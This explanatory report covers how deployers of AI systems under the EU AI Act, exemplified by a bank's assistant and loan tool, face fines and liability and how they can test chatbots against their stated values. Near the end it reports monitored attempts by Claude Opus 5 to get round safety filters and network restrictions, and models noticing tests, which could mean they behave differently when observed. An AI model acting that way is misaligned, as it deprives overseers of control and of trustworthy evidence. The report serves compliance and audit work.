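A breach of Article 50 can bring a fine of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, a figure also given in Human x AI Europe's *The Commission's Transparency Consultation* (2026). The same maximum applies to a deployer that breaches Article 26. As with model providers, the limit is normally the higher of the two amounts, so a bank with a turnover of €2 billion risks a fine of up to €60 million. For small and medium-sized companies, and the slightly larger "small mid-caps", the limit is the lower amount, which is €600,000 for a lender with a turnover of €20 million.

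The Act as adopted in 2024 does not include Articles 4, 27 or 86 among the provisions that carry the 3% fine. The Omnibus changed the rules on fines, but neither Orrick's nor Cobalt's summary lists Article 27 as an addition. A bank that skips its Article 27 impact assessment therefore does not appear to risk the 3% fine for that omission alone.

The bank could still face consequences. Member states set their own penalties for breaches of the Act, and these may cover breaches that are not on the list, so the bank needs to check national law. Anyone who suspects a breach can complain to the market surveillance authority. If the authority has sufficient reason to think a system presents a risk, it must check compliance with all the Act's duties, including Article 27, and can require corrections within 15 working days or less. A deployer that gives an authority incorrect, incomplete or misleading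 information in reply to a request risks a separate fine of up to €7.5 million or 1% of turnover, so backdating an assessment written after the request would be much worse than admitting that none exists.

When authorities set a fine, they consider whether the organisation acted negligently, what it did to limit the harm, how far it cooperated and whether it reported the breach itself. The incident register and the record of changes are the bank's best evidence on all four points, provided staff wrote the entries when the events happened.

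## Who else demands proof from deployers

The bank can meet the Act's duties for its customer assistant with a few pages of records. But if the assistant tells a customer that repaying a loan early is free and the bank then charges €400, the customer can claim the money under ordinary civil law, and the bank will have to explain how it checks the assistant's answers. Regulators, business customers and insurers may ask for the same explanation. Some want to know what the assistant tells people, while others will accept a document.

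### Courts and chatbots

The best-known case is *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), decided by the Civil Resolution Tribunal, a small-claims body in British Columbia. In November 2022 Air Canada's chatbot told Jake Moffatt, whose grandmother had just died, that passengers could claim a reduced bereavement fare within 90 days of the ticket's issue, even after travelling. The airline did not allow claims after travel, according to another page of its website. Air Canada argued that it was not liable for the chatbot's information. The tribunal called this "a remarkable submission" and ordered the airline to pay C$812.02, including C$650.88 in damages.

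Air Canada did not explain how its chatbot worked or produce the contract terms it relied on. It also did not show what the bereavement fare would have been, so the tribunal accepted Moffatt's figure of C$380 per flight. The claim was for negligent misrepresentation, which depends on whether a company took reasonable care to be accurate, so records of testing the chatbot might have helped the airline.

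They would have helped less in Germany. The law firm DLA Piper's *The emerging common law of chatbots* (2026) describes a ruling by the Higher Regional Court of Hamm on Aesthetify, a company that offers beauty treatments. Its chatbot had falsely told users that its two managing directors, both doctors, were specialists in plastic and aesthetic surgery. The company argued that the chatbot worked autonomously, and that a contractor had built it using only accurate text from the company's website. (DLA Piper's headline has the doctors liable, but the judgment is against their company.)

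The court treated the false answers as Aesthetify's own commercial conduct, because the company had set the chatbot's limits and had shown its control by easily reprogramming it after a consumer organisation complained. On this reasoning, careful testing would not have excused the false answers. The court added that Aesthetify would have lost even under a test of reasonable care, because patients would obviously ask about the doctors' qualifications. It left open what happens when a user provokes a false answer with a leading question.

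After an injunction, each further breach can bring a fine of up to €250,000 if the company is at fault, so Aesthetify needs to show that it did what it could to prevent one. A new instruction in the prompt is hard to rely on, even after testing. If testers ask the question in 300 ways and get no false answer, the true rate of false answers could still be as high as about 1%, at 95% confidence. At that rate, 5,000 users would get about 50 false answers. Aesthetify also added a filter that suppresses the German word for a medical specialist, which is cruder but much easier to check.

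A Munich court ruled against Google in May 2026 after its AI Overviews, the summaries above its search results, falsely connected two publishers to scams. According to Techdirt's *German Court Says Google Is Liable For False Claims* (2026), none of the linked sources made that connection, and the court rejected Google's argument that users could check for themselves. The ruling's published headnotes, LG München I (2026), also state that Google cannot use the liability protections for hosting services and search engines. Google plans to appeal. In LG Berlin II (2026), however, a court refused a perfume company an injunction over AI-generated content about imitation fragrances.

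DLA Piper suggests that courts may be "effectively holding companies strictly liable" for their chatbots' statements. That description fits Hamm better than Moffatt, where the tribunal considered whether the company had taken reasonable care. The firm acknowledges that neither case involved a major incident or a high-level court, and the Hamm court allowed an appeal to the Federal Court of Justice. DLA Piper knew of no similar decision in the US, although California has barred defendants from arguing that an AI system caused harm autonomously.

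The payouts are small too. Suppose 50,000 customers a year use the bank's assistant and 7% get a wrong answer, the rate in the bank's own test. If one in 100 of those 3,500 customers wins €500, the bank pays €17,500 a year, which could well be less than the cost of proper testing. The risk of an injunction gives the bank a stronger incentive to test properly.

### Product liability

The European Parliament and Council's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024) revises the EU's rules on defective products. It treats software as a product, and an injured person does not have to prove that the manufacturer was at fault. The revised rules apply to products that reach the market or enter service from 9 December 2026.

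A company that only uses someone else's software is not liable under these rules. But the definition of a manufacturer includes anyone who develops a product for their own use, or who presents themselves as its maker by putting their name on it. The bank is therefore the manufacturer of its loan tool. It could also become the manufacturer of the assistant by putting its own name and logo on the vendor's software. The bank could easily miss this, because under the AI Act relabelling makes a company the provider only if the system is high-risk.

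The directive covers death, injury, medically recognised psychological harm, damage to property that is not used only for professional purposes, and the loss of private data. It does not cover purely financial losses, such as the €400 fee or the cost of a wrongly refused loan. ActuIA's *Agents IA* (2026) makes the same distinction for companies that sell AI agents under their own brand, and cites JPMorgan as a firm that leaves the client to bear the losses its agent causes. A customer could claim from the bank if its software destroyed family photos on a phone, but the directive matters much more to a company whose chatbot gives health advice.

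A claimant with a plausible case can ask the court to make the company disclose relevant evidence. The court must keep the request proportionate and can protect trade secrets. It can also require the company to present the evidence in an understandable form, so handing over a million lines of raw logs may not be enough. The court presumes that the product was defective in any of these situations:

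- The company fails to disclose relevant evidence that it has.
- The product breaks a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent that kind of harm.
- An obvious malfunction in ordinary or foreseeable use caused the damage.
- Proof is excessively difficult, for example because the technology is complex, and the claimant shows that a defect is likely.

The company can rebut each presumption, for which it needs evidence of its own.

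Not testing software is a poor way to avoid liability, even though it leaves a company with no record of known faults to disclose. The company would have little evidence to rebut the other presumptions. It could argue that nobody could have discovered the defect, but that defence depends on the objective state of scientific knowledge, so it fails if an ordinary test would have found the fault. The right to compensation normally lasts ten years, whereas the AI Act requires deployers to keep their logs for at least six months. A disclaimer in the chat window does not exclude liability.

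No court has applied these rules yet, so it is hard to say how judges will deal with a language model that gives a harmful answer once in 10,000 attempts.

### The withdrawn AI Liability Directive

In 2022, the European Commission proposed a second law, for claims based on fault. Teichmann explains that if a company had broken an AI Act requirement, courts would have presumed that the breach caused any harm of the kind the requirement was meant to prevent. His article treats the proposal as pending, but the Commission withdrew it in 2025. A person who is wrongly refused a loan must therefore rely mainly on national law, and may have to prove what happened inside a tool that only the bank can examine.

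Stanciuc (2026), in *Von der Leyen's centrist allies clash over AI liability rules*, reports that Socialist and Green members of the European Parliament called in October for a new liability law. The Green member Kim van Sparrentak wanted it to cover testing and development as well. Arba Kokalari, from the centre-right, answered that the AI Act already gives the EU a full rulebook. Her answer is incomplete because the Act's fines do not compensate the people harmed. Supporters of a new law still have to decide who should pay when a model maker, a vendor and a bank have each contributed to an error. Jahangir (2026), in *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?*, discussed that difficulty with the Socialist member Brando Benifei.

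### Data protection authorities

The bank's loan tool and assistant both process personal data, so data protection authorities can already demand evidence about them. The GDPR, the EU's data protection law, requires organisations to be able to show that they comply. Teichmann expects some overlap between authorities, with one checking a system's accuracy while another checks whether the organisation may use the data. The Dutch data protection authority expects a role in enforcing the AI Act, and its German counterparts have argued for one.

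In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), a phone company had refused someone a contract because of an automated credit assessment. The EU's Court of Justice held that the person was entitled to an explanation of the procedure and principles actually applied to their data, and that a complex formula alone was not enough. Well before the AI Act's own right to an explanation starts in December 2027, the bank may therefore need logs good enough to explain a refusal.

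Keeping logs can also conflict with the GDPR, which allows an organisation to keep only the personal data it needs. Teichmann thinks a legal duty to keep logs can justify storing them, and that replacing names with codes would reduce the conflict. This justification works for the loan tool once the duty applies. The Act does not require the bank to log the assistant's chats, so the bank needs another legal basis for keeping them.

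### Promises about responsible AI

The Hamm case was about a false statement to consumers, and the same area of law can apply to a company's promises about its AI. Under the EU's directive on unfair commercial practices, a company can mislead consumers by breaking a code of conduct that it claims in its marketing to follow, if the commitment is firm and verifiable. False claims about a product or service can also be misleading.

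If a bank advertises that a trained employee reviews every refused loan, the claim is false when its officers approve refusals in bulk. Advertising that it is "committed to responsible AI" promises very little that anyone could check, so companies have a reason to keep their promises vague. A bank that wants others to be able to check its promise should keep time-stamped records of each review.

In February 2025, the US Federal Trade Commission finalised an order against DoNotPay, which had advertised a "robot lawyer". The Commission alleged that the company had never tested whether its chatbot's work matched a human lawyer's. DoNotPay needed test results to support its claim, and a policy on ethical AI would not have been enough. That claim was about ability, though, which is easier to test than a value such as fairness.

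### Public buyers and business customers

A public authority can demand more in a contract than the Act requires. The EU's model contractual clauses for AI, updated in March 2025, include a full version for high-risk systems and a light version for other systems. A city that buys a simple chatbot can use the light version to get commitments from the supplier that the Act does not require. The clauses are voluntary, but a supplier that refuses them may lose the contract. It is unclear how many authorities use them. The bank could face such clauses if it ran a loan scheme for a regional government.

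Whether a clause produces useful evidence depends on its wording. A buyer that can try 200 of its own questions before paying finds out how the chatbot answers them, whereas a clause requiring a description of the supplier's risk management gets the buyer only a document.

Business customers often send questionnaires. A company choosing a bank might ask whether the bank has an AI policy, tests its systems and keeps a person involved. The bank could truthfully answer yes to all three after a single afternoon of testing. The company would learn more by asking for the date of the last test, the number of questions in it, the error rate and the five worst answers.

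There is little independent evidence on how often customers ask such questions or reject a supplier over the answers. Consultancies and compliance software firms publish surveys on the subject, but they have a commercial interest in it because they sell help with the questionnaires.

### Insurers

An insurer that covers AI risks has a reason to ask how a system behaves. If the insurer excluded those risks, a bank would lose its cover for them however good its tests were, so the insurer would have no such reason to ask. Exclusions are therefore weaker evidence of a demand for proof than they first appear.

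Insurance exclusions for AI are spreading in the US. In *Insurer Interest in AI Exclusions Growing as Risk Becomes Omnipresent*, Jergler (2026) reported in July that insurers appeared to be preparing to exclude AI risk. The Insurance Services Office, which drafts standard policy wording and is unrelated to the standards body behind ISO/IEC 42001, has an exclusion for generative AI. In *The AI clause that may already be on your contractor client's policy*, Rosanes (2026) counted 2,369 records of generative AI exclusions in force in August and found no product from state-licensed insurers to replace the lost cover. In September, *ISO's generative AI exclusion is already on thousands of CGL policies* (Rosanes, 2026) reported the exclusion on thousands of general liability policies. Without the total number of policies, neither figure shows how common the exclusion is.

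Most insurers have not gone that far. A think tank's report, covered in *Think-tank warns brokers against assuming AI is covered* (Rosanes, 2026), found that most had said nothing about AI, which could leave claims in dispute. Erin Kenneally, interviewed in *AI Exclusions Are Spreading. Most Companies Don't Know They've Lost Cover* (Hinton, 2026), says that insurers are writing AI out of policies faster than they are writing it in. She also says that standard cybersecurity controls did not help in 92% of AI incidents. If so, a security certificate would tell an insurer little about a company's AI risk. But Kenneally's company aims to supply underwriters with better evidence, so she has an interest in insurers seeing their current evidence as inadequate.

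This evidence is mostly American, and European insurers may react differently. The bank should ask its broker in writing whether its policies cover a wrong answer from the assistant.

### Investors, staff and the press

Investors can also rely on false claims about AI. In January 2025 the US Securities and Exchange Commission found that Presto Automation had misled investors about its voice system for drive-through restaurants. The company claimed that the system removed the need for human order-taking, but people had to step in for the vast majority of orders. A log of those interventions would have shown that the claim was false. The case is evidence that regulators protect investors, but weaker evidence that investors ask for logs themselves.

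Employees can notice things no questionnaire would reveal, such as that loan officers never overrule a score. Since August 2026, EU whistleblower rules have protected people who report breaches of the AI Act. Journalists can test a public chatbot without permission, and a screenshot of one absurd answer is enough for a story, though it does not show how often the chatbot is wrong.

### Behaviour or paperwork

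Almost any of these groups could ask for evidence of how the system behaves, but a document is easier to supply and quicker to read. The table gives examples for the bank.

| Who asks | Paperwork | Evidence of behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| Court | Policy on checking the assistant | The disputed chat, and earlier tests of the same question |
| Data protection authority | Data protection impact assessment | The logged inputs and reasons for one refusal |
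| Consumer authority | Code of conduct | Times and results of staff reviews |
| Public buyer | Description of risk management | The buyer's own trial |
| Business customer | Completed questionnaire | Error rate, with the questions and date |
| Insurer | Signed application form | Past incidents and test results |
| Investor | Statement in the annual report | How often staff had to step in |

Supporters of outside pressure argue that it works faster than regulation, and the Hamm case is a good example. The consumer organisation sent its warning a week after the chatbot gave false answers, and Aesthetify switched it off immediately, while the Act's high-risk duties are still a year away.

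Sceptics reply that most of this pressure only produces reassuring documents. That fairly describes many questionnaires, and exclusions do not produce even a document. In Hamm the pressure did change the chatbot's behaviour, but only narrowly, since a chatbot that can no longer use the word for a medical specialist may still invent a price or a treatment.

Outside pressure works best when the person affected can see the mistake. A customer can screenshot a false fee and send it to a lawyer or a newspaper. An applicant refused a loan sees only their own refusal and cannot tell whether the tool makes more mistakes about people with irregular income. Finding that out requires the bank's records, so outside pressure is a poor substitute for the Act's duties for the loan tool.

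## Testing a system against the organisation's stated values

The bank promises on its website never to steer customers in financial difficulty towards more debt. The AI Act does not require the customer assistant to keep this promise, because the Act has no general rule that a system must match its owner's values statement. The closest equivalent is the model specification that signatories of the Code of Practice must report for systemic-risk models. Chan's *Transparency into Model Spec Adherence* argues that even these signatories probably have to document adherence only for behaviour linked to a systemic risk.

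People still ask for proof because they act on such promises. A customer who has missed a mortgage payment might tell the assistant about it only because of what the website says. If the assistant then suggests a loan, the promise has made the customer worse off, and a consumer authority may consider that promise misleading. Chan similarly argues that, without evidence, people may trust a model that doesn't follow its published specification, or avoid one that does. He also cites a US executive order requiring language models bought by the federal government to be truthful and open about ideological judgements. Official guidance lists what agencies can ask vendors to show.

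### Three layers of audit

*Auditing Large Language Models* (Mökander, Schuett and colleagues, 2023) divides auditing into three layers. The last column applies them to the bank's assistant.

| Layer | What the auditor examines | Access needed | What the bank can do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Governance | The model developer's procedures, development records and division of responsibilities | Staff, premises and internal documents | Ask for documents |
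| Model | Performance, robustness, truthfulness, and how easily outsiders can extract training data | The model's parameters and training data | Read published results and ask for more |
| Application | The finished product's purpose and its effects on people | Usually only inputs, outputs and public documents | Run the whole audit |

An application audit has two parts. The functionality audit checks whether the product's purpose is lawful and ethical and suits the underlying model. The impact audit examines how the outputs affect people, regardless of the product's purpose, both before release and continuously afterwards. Mökander and colleagues consider application audits well suited to checking an organisation's own ethics principles, so the debt promise belongs in this audit. The bank can run the audit itself if its vendor contract allows testing.

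Findings from each layer of auditing can guide tests at the others. If a model audit finds that the model tends to agree with whatever a user has already decided, the bank should test how the assistant responds to customers who have already decided to borrow. The bank deals with a vendor rather than the model maker, so it can't run the model audit itself and has to ask for the results.

Mökander and colleagues left out governance audits of companies that build on models because there are too many such companies. A single bank can still audit its own governance. It can check who approves changes to the assistant's instructions and whether anyone earns a bonus for loans sold through the chat. The bank should know about any such bonuses before it writes any tests.

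### Turning the promise into a test

The bank starts by collecting its commitments from the website, advertisements, annual report, code of conduct and staff policies, recording the exact wording and date of each. The wording often varies. On its website, the bank may promise "never" to do something that it only "seeks to avoid" in its annual report. If customers can see the stronger version, the bank should test the system against that one. An auditor should make a separate list, since the bank's list may omit awkward promises.

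Chan suggests that deployers might write specifications for their own products. He thinks these could be more useful than the model maker's, because a company that serves every industry is unlikely to specify how its model should handle specialised questions. For example, only a bank would write a rule for customers in arrears.

Next, the bank turns each commitment into behaviour that can visibly pass or fail. The debt promise contains three expressions that two reasonable people could read differently, so the bank defines them:

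- **In financial difficulty:** the customer mentions a missed payment, unpaid essential bills or borrowing to repay other debts, or the assistant can see arrears on the account.
- **Steer:** the assistant recommends, links to or praises a credit product, whether or not the customer asked about it.
- **More debt:** a new loan or card, a higher overdraft limit, or a consolidation loan that increases the total the customer will repay.

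Two employees can check these definitions by separately scoring the same 50 sample answers. If they disagree on ten, the definitions need more work.

The bank also needs to record each test. *It Is Time to Develop an Auditing Framework* (Wang and Singh, 2024) proposes a simple template: the question put to the chatbot, the value under test, the expected response, the source that justifies that expectation, the actual response, and the result. The source is easy to leave out, but without it nobody can tell whether the expected response came from the promise or from the tester's own opinion.

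### Settling conflicts between values

The bank also promises to answer questions about its products fully. If a customer in arrears asks for the cheapest loan, a full answer could break its promise about debt. The bank might decide that the assistant should state the price neutrally, explain the help available to people in arrears, and not link to the application form. A manager with authority over both promises has to make that decision before testing starts. Otherwise each scorer will decide alone, and the results will depend on who scored which answer.

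Long documents contain unintended conflicts. In *Detecting Inconsistencies in Model Specifications with LLM-as-Verifier Reasoning*, Xie, Pawagi and colleagues (2026) divided OpenAI's published specification into 405 rules and grouped the related ones. They then had a language model look for situations in which two rules of equal rank applied and no answer could satisfy both. The model had to describe a concrete situation and show that nothing else in the specification resolved the conflict.

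The model reported 13 conflicts, and people confirmed five. In one, a rule forbids OpenAI's models from changing parts of a text that the user didn't ask to change, while another requires code to be runnable. Both rules apply when a user submits faulty code and asks only for explanatory comments. OpenAI's staff responded positively to all five reports and began discussing them.

Eight of the 13 reports are unconfirmed, so the method finds only possible conflicts, which people then have to check. It can't show that a specification is free of conflicts, because nobody knows how many it missed. A bank with ten commitments doesn't need the method, because two people can read through all 45 pairs in an afternoon.

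### Writing scenarios and running the whole system

Ordinary scenarios should resemble what customers write. The best source is old chats with the personal details removed, because customers in financial difficulty rarely say so directly. They might ask, for example, whether a payment can go out on Friday instead of Tuesday.

Adversarial scenarios test whether the system keeps the promise under pressure. Zhang, Sleight and colleagues (2025), in *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models*, started with neutral questions that involved two competing values, then wrote versions in which the user clearly favoured one of them. The bank can do the same by rewriting "What can I do about my overdraft?" as "I've decided to take out another loan, so just tell me the fastest one" or "My debt adviser says a bigger overdraft is fine". In other scenarios, the customer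 can mention the missed payment only in the twentieth message, or switch language halfway through.

The bank also needs test cases with customers who are not in financial difficulty and want a loan, because a useless assistant that refuses to discuss credit with anyone would pass every test of the debt promise.

Testers should run the tests on the whole deployed system, through the app customers use, with test accounts that show realistic arrears. The vendor's instructions, the bank's documents, the filters and the screen design can all break the promise even if the model behaves well. For example, the assistant might suggest a repayment plan while the app displays a "You're pre-approved for €5,000" button underneath, which a test of the model alone would miss. For each run, testers should save the full conversation, a screenshot, and the versions of the model, instructions and documents.

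### Scoring by people and by a judging model

People should score the first set of answers, because the bank needs human verdicts to check any automated scoring against. If a conversation takes three minutes to read, one person needs 50 hours to read 1,000. That is practical once but not after every update, so most large tests use a judging model, which is a language model that receives the definitions and the conversation and returns a verdict with reasons.

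Judging models make mistakes, and the mistakes differ between models. Zhang and colleagues had three models check 5,000 answers against OpenAI's specification. Claude 4 Sonnet flagged 48.1% as non-compliant or ambiguous, Gemini 2.5 Pro 36.5% and o3 35.5%. Depending on the pair, two judges agreed on 68% to 77% of the answers. Fleiss' kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, was 0.42.

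In one case, the judge models disagreed about a response to a user who had asked for a bank's loan-underwriting algorithm. The response stated that the model had no access to one but gave a simplified educational example. Claude 4 Sonnet passed the response, while o3 failed it for lacking a disclaimer about financial advice. A bank could therefore get either result if it chose its judge carelessly.

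*Introducing Model Spec Evals* (Guo and Wolfe, 2026) describes how OpenAI reduces this problem. Every test has a short rubric explaining what compliance means in that scenario. Staff wrote sample answers, labelled them compliant or non-compliant, and checked whether the judge reached the same verdicts using the rubric. When it did not, they checked whether the rubric, the judge or the human label was wrong. The judge scores each answer five times, and OpenAI uses the median score.

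The bank should also measure how often its judge is wrong, because it can then correct the result:

true failure rate = (share flagged − false-alarm rate) ÷ (share of failures caught − false-alarm rate)

Suppose the judge catches 90% of failures, wrongly flags 3% of good answers, and flags 5% of answers overall:

(0.05 − 0.03) ÷ (0.90 − 0.03) ≈ 0.023

The true failure rate is about 2.3%, less than half the rate the judge reported. In 10,000 answers, the judge would flag about 207 real failures and 293 good answers, and miss another 23 failures.

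The accuracy of this correction depends on the accuracy of the error rates used. If the false-alarm rate were 4% instead of 3%, the corrected failure rate would drop to 1.2%. If the bank had estimated the 3% from only 200 good answers, six of which the judge flagged, the real false-alarm rate could be from about 1.4% to 6.4%, and the corrected figure would be nearly worthless. With 2,000 good answers, the range narrows to 2.3% to 3.8%. For a rare failure, it may be simpler to have people read everything the judge flags, plus a random sample of what it passes.

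### What a failure rate means

Suppose the bank runs 1,000 scenarios, people score all the answers, and 12 answers break the promise. The failure rate is 1.2%, with a 95% confidence interval of about 0.7% to 2.1%. Even with no failures, the true rate could be as high as about 0.3%. No number of tests can prove that the system never breaks the promise, so the bank should publish the number of scenarios, the number of failures and the date.

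These figures assume the scenarios are independent. If the bank wrote 50 situations and reworded each one 20 times, it has much less information than 1,000 separate situations would give, and the true interval is wider. The bank should also look at which situations produced the failures. If all 12 involve gambling debts, that pattern is far more informative than the average.

The rate in the scenarios is not the rate in live use, because the bank chose the mix. Say 600 scenarios were ordinary, with two failures, and 400 were adversarial, with ten. The failure rates are 0.33% and 2.5%. If only one in 100 real conversations resembles the adversarial set, the expected rate in live use is:

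0.99 × 0.33% + 0.01 × 2.5% ≈ 0.36%

If 2,000 of the assistant's 50,000 customers are in difficulty and each raises the subject once a year, about seven will get an answer that breaks the promise. Applying 1.2% to all 50,000 customers would give 600. Seven is also a rough estimate, because it depends on only two failures in ordinary scenarios. The plausible range is roughly 2 to 24.

Reweighting also assumes that the ordinary scenarios are realistic, and the bank can't be sure of this until it looks at real conversations. Customers may write for longer, or hide their problems better, than the testers imagined. The model may also behave differently if it recognises a test. Anthropic reported that Claude Sonnet 5 followed its constitution, the company's name for Claude's specification, better than the previous Sonnet model. But Anthropic also reported that Sonnet 5 said significantly more often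 than earlier models that it was being tested.

Scenario results and live monitoring can measure different things. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 reports particularly high adherence to the constitution in automated scenarios. It also reports that, in fewer than 0.01% of monitored outputs from internal use, the model was found trying to get round safety filters or network restrictions or, more rarely, to access a service illegitimately. That figure comes from actual work, but it includes only the attempts that the monitoring detected. The bank needs both kinds of evidence, so every month it should have people read a random sample of real chats with customers in arrears, under strict privacy controls.

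### Fixing failures and testing again

The right fix depends on whether the failure came from, for example, the vendor's instructions, an old marketing document that the assistant looked up, or the app's "pre-approved" button. Sometimes the honest fix is to change the promise. If the bank wants the assistant to offer consolidation loans to people in arrears, its website should not imply that it won't.

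Engineers will use the 12 failed scenarios to work out what went wrong, so it proves little if the system passes those 12 afterwards. The bank should keep some scenarios secret from the engineers or write new ones. It should also be careful about claiming improvement, even if failures fall from 12 in 1,000 to five in 1,000 new scenarios. The fix has probably helped in that case, but a fall at least that large would happen about 7% of the time even if the fix had done nothing.

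The bank needs to retest whenever the model, instructions, documents, filters or credit products change, but it may not hear about every change. Chan recalls that in July 2025 an unauthorised change to the system prompt of Grok, xAI's chatbot, led it to make frequent antisemitic comments. A short automatic test every night would catch a fault that serious but not a small one, since a system that fails 1.5% of the time could pass even 200 scenarios without a failure.

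### Do models follow their developers' specifications?

Early audits of chatbots' values had no detailed specification to work from. Wang and Singh took their values from US laws against discrimination and tested GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 on questions about work. Both models' answers to factual questions about salaries, job descriptions and education matched official sources and showed no gender bias. The researchers then asked for ten stories, ten poems and ten limericks about each of many common occupations and counted the pronouns.

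The share of texts with female pronouns followed the share of women in each job, with correlations of 0.97 to 0.99. In GPT-3.5's stories, 90% of nurses and no construction labourers were female. Wang and Singh expected an even split, so they recorded a failure. But they also asked whether the actual workforce might be the right standard, and the same stories would pass by that standard.

Later studies could test models against the developers' own rules. *SpecEval* (Ahmed, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) sets a minimum standard that a developer's model should follow its published rules when the developer's own model is the judge. The study took 118 rules from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google and used GPT-4.1 to write test prompts, keeping 20 for each rule. Anthropic's model complied in 81.6% of cases, OpenAI's in 75.9% and Google's in 64%.

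These are not failure rates for ordinary use, because Ahmed and colleagues chose prompts that had produced a range of good and bad answers. The prompts may also have been unusually hard for OpenAI's models, since the researchers used GPT-4.1's answers to choose them. Google's low score is the least reliable because its rules came from a 2022 paper on a chatbot called Sparrow, and Chan considers it unclear whether they still apply to the company's models.

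To find the hardest cases, Zhang and colleagues generated more than 300,000 questions that force a choice between two values, such as following instructions and giving sound business advice, and put them to 12 models. They then checked five OpenAI models against OpenAI's specification, counting an answer as a failure if at least two of the three judges found it non-compliant or ambiguous. All five models failed on 1.1% of a random sample of 1,000 questions, and on 5.1% of the questions where their answers had differed widely.

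If five quite different answers all break the rules, the rules may be impossible to follow. Zhang and colleagues found contradictions, for example between assuming that users have good intentions and refusing risky requests. But Xie and colleagues object that disagreement between models is indirect evidence of a contradiction. Models can also disagree because of their training, and if they all resolve a contradiction in the same way, comparing their answers won't reveal it.

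OpenAI's own test is broader but easier. Guo and Wolfe used 596 short conversations to cover 225 clauses of the specification, fewer than three per clause. In one conversation, the developer has told the model to answer every message with a single haiku, and the user asks for three. GPT-4o complied with the specification in 72% of the conversations, GPT-5 Thinking in 89% and the later GPT-5.4 Thinking in 87%.

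The rise from 72% is too large to be chance, although some of it is due to changes in the specification after OpenAI trained the older model. The two-point gap between the newer models amounts to about 12 conversations and could easily be chance. GPT-5 Thinking, the model with the highest score, was also the judge, which is slightly awkward. Guo and Wolfe warn against taking the absolute scores too seriously, since they did not weight the conversations by importance or by how often they occur in real use. They also used everyday requests, without trick questions.

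Newer models have replaced all of these, but the studies are still good evidence that a published specification does not guarantee the behaviour it describes, and that the measured rate depends heavily on how testers choose their questions. None of them tested a deployer's finished product, so they don't show how often the bank's assistant breaks the debt promise.

### Vague values, biased judges and easy promises

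Many values are too vague to test. *Pragmatic auditing* (Benbouzid, Plociennik and colleagues, 2024) cites research showing that ethics guidelines have little influence on developers' decisions, mostly because they are too abstract. Turning a value into a number can make things worse. Mökander and colleagues invoke Goodhart's law, which holds that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. An assistant tuned never to mention credit would score perfectly on the debt promise but could leave a customer unaware of a cheaper way to repay.

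Testing a system against a stated value forces someone to choose a meaning for that value and write it down. Wang and Singh's stories passed or failed depending on which standard was applied, and a reader who prefers the other standard can see where to disagree. In *A Blueprint for Auditing Generative AI*, Mökander, Curl and Kshirsagar (2024) accept that audits cannot guarantee an ethical system, but argue that they make hidden choices visible. Testing works for the bank's debt promise but much less well for "we put people first", which the bank should list as untested instead of inventing a score for it.

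The judging model may also share the assistant's faults. If both come from the same developer, both may consider a consolidation loan helpful, and the judge will pass answers that it should fail. Ahmed and colleagues found that average scores from three developers' judges were similar to those from each developer's own judge, which offers some reassurance. But judges from different companies can still make the same mistake. In one test, judges failed models that explained how to perform CPR in an emergency. The judges followed the wording of OpenAI's rule on preventing imminent harm, which called for disclaimers and generic advice, and missed the rule's purpose.

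A judge from another developer helps, but human verdicts help more. The bank can plant known failures among the answers, including subtle ones such as a friendly mention of a higher overdraft limit, and count how many the judge catches. The bank needs to repeat this test after a major update, because a new model may fail in ways that the old examples don't cover.

The hardest objection to answer is that organisations choose the values their systems are tested against. A bank could promise that its assistant is polite, test it 10,000 times and publish an excellent result. Benbouzid and colleagues point out that checking a system against its developers' own definition of quality cannot reveal blind spots. Chan worries that pressure to prove adherence could lead developers to make their specifications vaguer or leave out difficult behaviour.

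Auditors can partly make up for this. Benbouzid and colleagues suggest that developers write a structured argument for why their system is good enough, and that auditors challenge it and add their own tests. For the bank, an auditor could compare the list of promises with customers' complaints. If most complaints are about debt and no promise mentions it, the auditor should report the omission.

An auditor can also check whether a promise changes how the system behaves. According to *Constitutional Adherence*, a summary of one of Anthropic's tests, the company concentrates on 40 areas where its constitution is specific enough to differ from what any well-behaved model would do. The bank could run its scenarios on the assistant with and without the bank's instructions about debt. If the assistant passes 99% of them either way, the model already did what the bank promised, and the result is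 little evidence of the bank's own efforts to protect customers in difficulty.

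## Choosing an auditor and judging the report

The bank has its own figure for how often the assistant breaks the debt promise, but a consumer organisation may well want one from an outside auditor. To get it, the bank has to choose the auditor, agree on what the auditor will examine, and decide who may read the result. The AI Act leaves nearly all of these decisions to the bank.

### Who does the work

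| Auditor | Suited to | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Internal audit team | Frequent checks by people who know where the records are | Works for the organisation it examines |
| Accountancy firm | Approvals, controls and samples of records, with a formal opinion | May have few people who can test a language model |
| Technical evaluator | Designing and running tests of behaviour | Often small, and may depend on a few clients |
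| Certification body | Comparing an organisation's management with a standard | Does not normally test individual AI systems |

Benbouzid and colleagues point out that an internal audit gives staff a reason to document their data, models and risks, which makes a system easier to trace. But outsiders have little reason to rely on the result. In *Frontier AI Auditing*, a proposal for auditing the developers of the most capable models, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) consider internal teams too close to the company to provide credible assurance.

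To check the debt promise, the bank needs a technical evaluator who can write scenarios and run them through the app. If it also wants an opinion on its claim that a trained employee reviews every refused loan, an accountancy firm could give one based on the records. Brundage and colleagues recommend that one lead auditor hire the specialists and take responsibility for the whole report. Otherwise, each firm may assume that another one checked the areas where their work meets.

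### Who pays and who may read the result

The audited company usually picks the auditor and pays the fee. Even if the fee does not depend on the result, the auditor may hope for next year's contract. Other professions often treat a client as a threat to independence once it provides 10% or 15% of a firm's fees. Brundage and colleagues suspect that auditors of leading AI developers may need a higher limit because there are so few of these developers. A higher limit would be practical, but it would relax the safeguard where each client has the most influence. They also want progress by the end of 2026 towards payment models in which the auditor does not depend on the audited company.

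The bank can reduce the pressure by having its board appoint the auditor for a fixed term, instead of leaving the choice to the department that runs the assistant.

An auditor's right to publish its findings matters as much as its fee. In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said that outside evaluators should be able to publish key findings "without editorial control", and OpenAI made a similar statement days later. But Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* (2026), citing two people familiar with the talks, reported that both companies had sought significant control over what evaluators could publish because they feared leaks of trade secrets. That fear is reasonable, but another person told Reuters that the information a developer wants to protect can overlap with what a reader needs to judge the risk.

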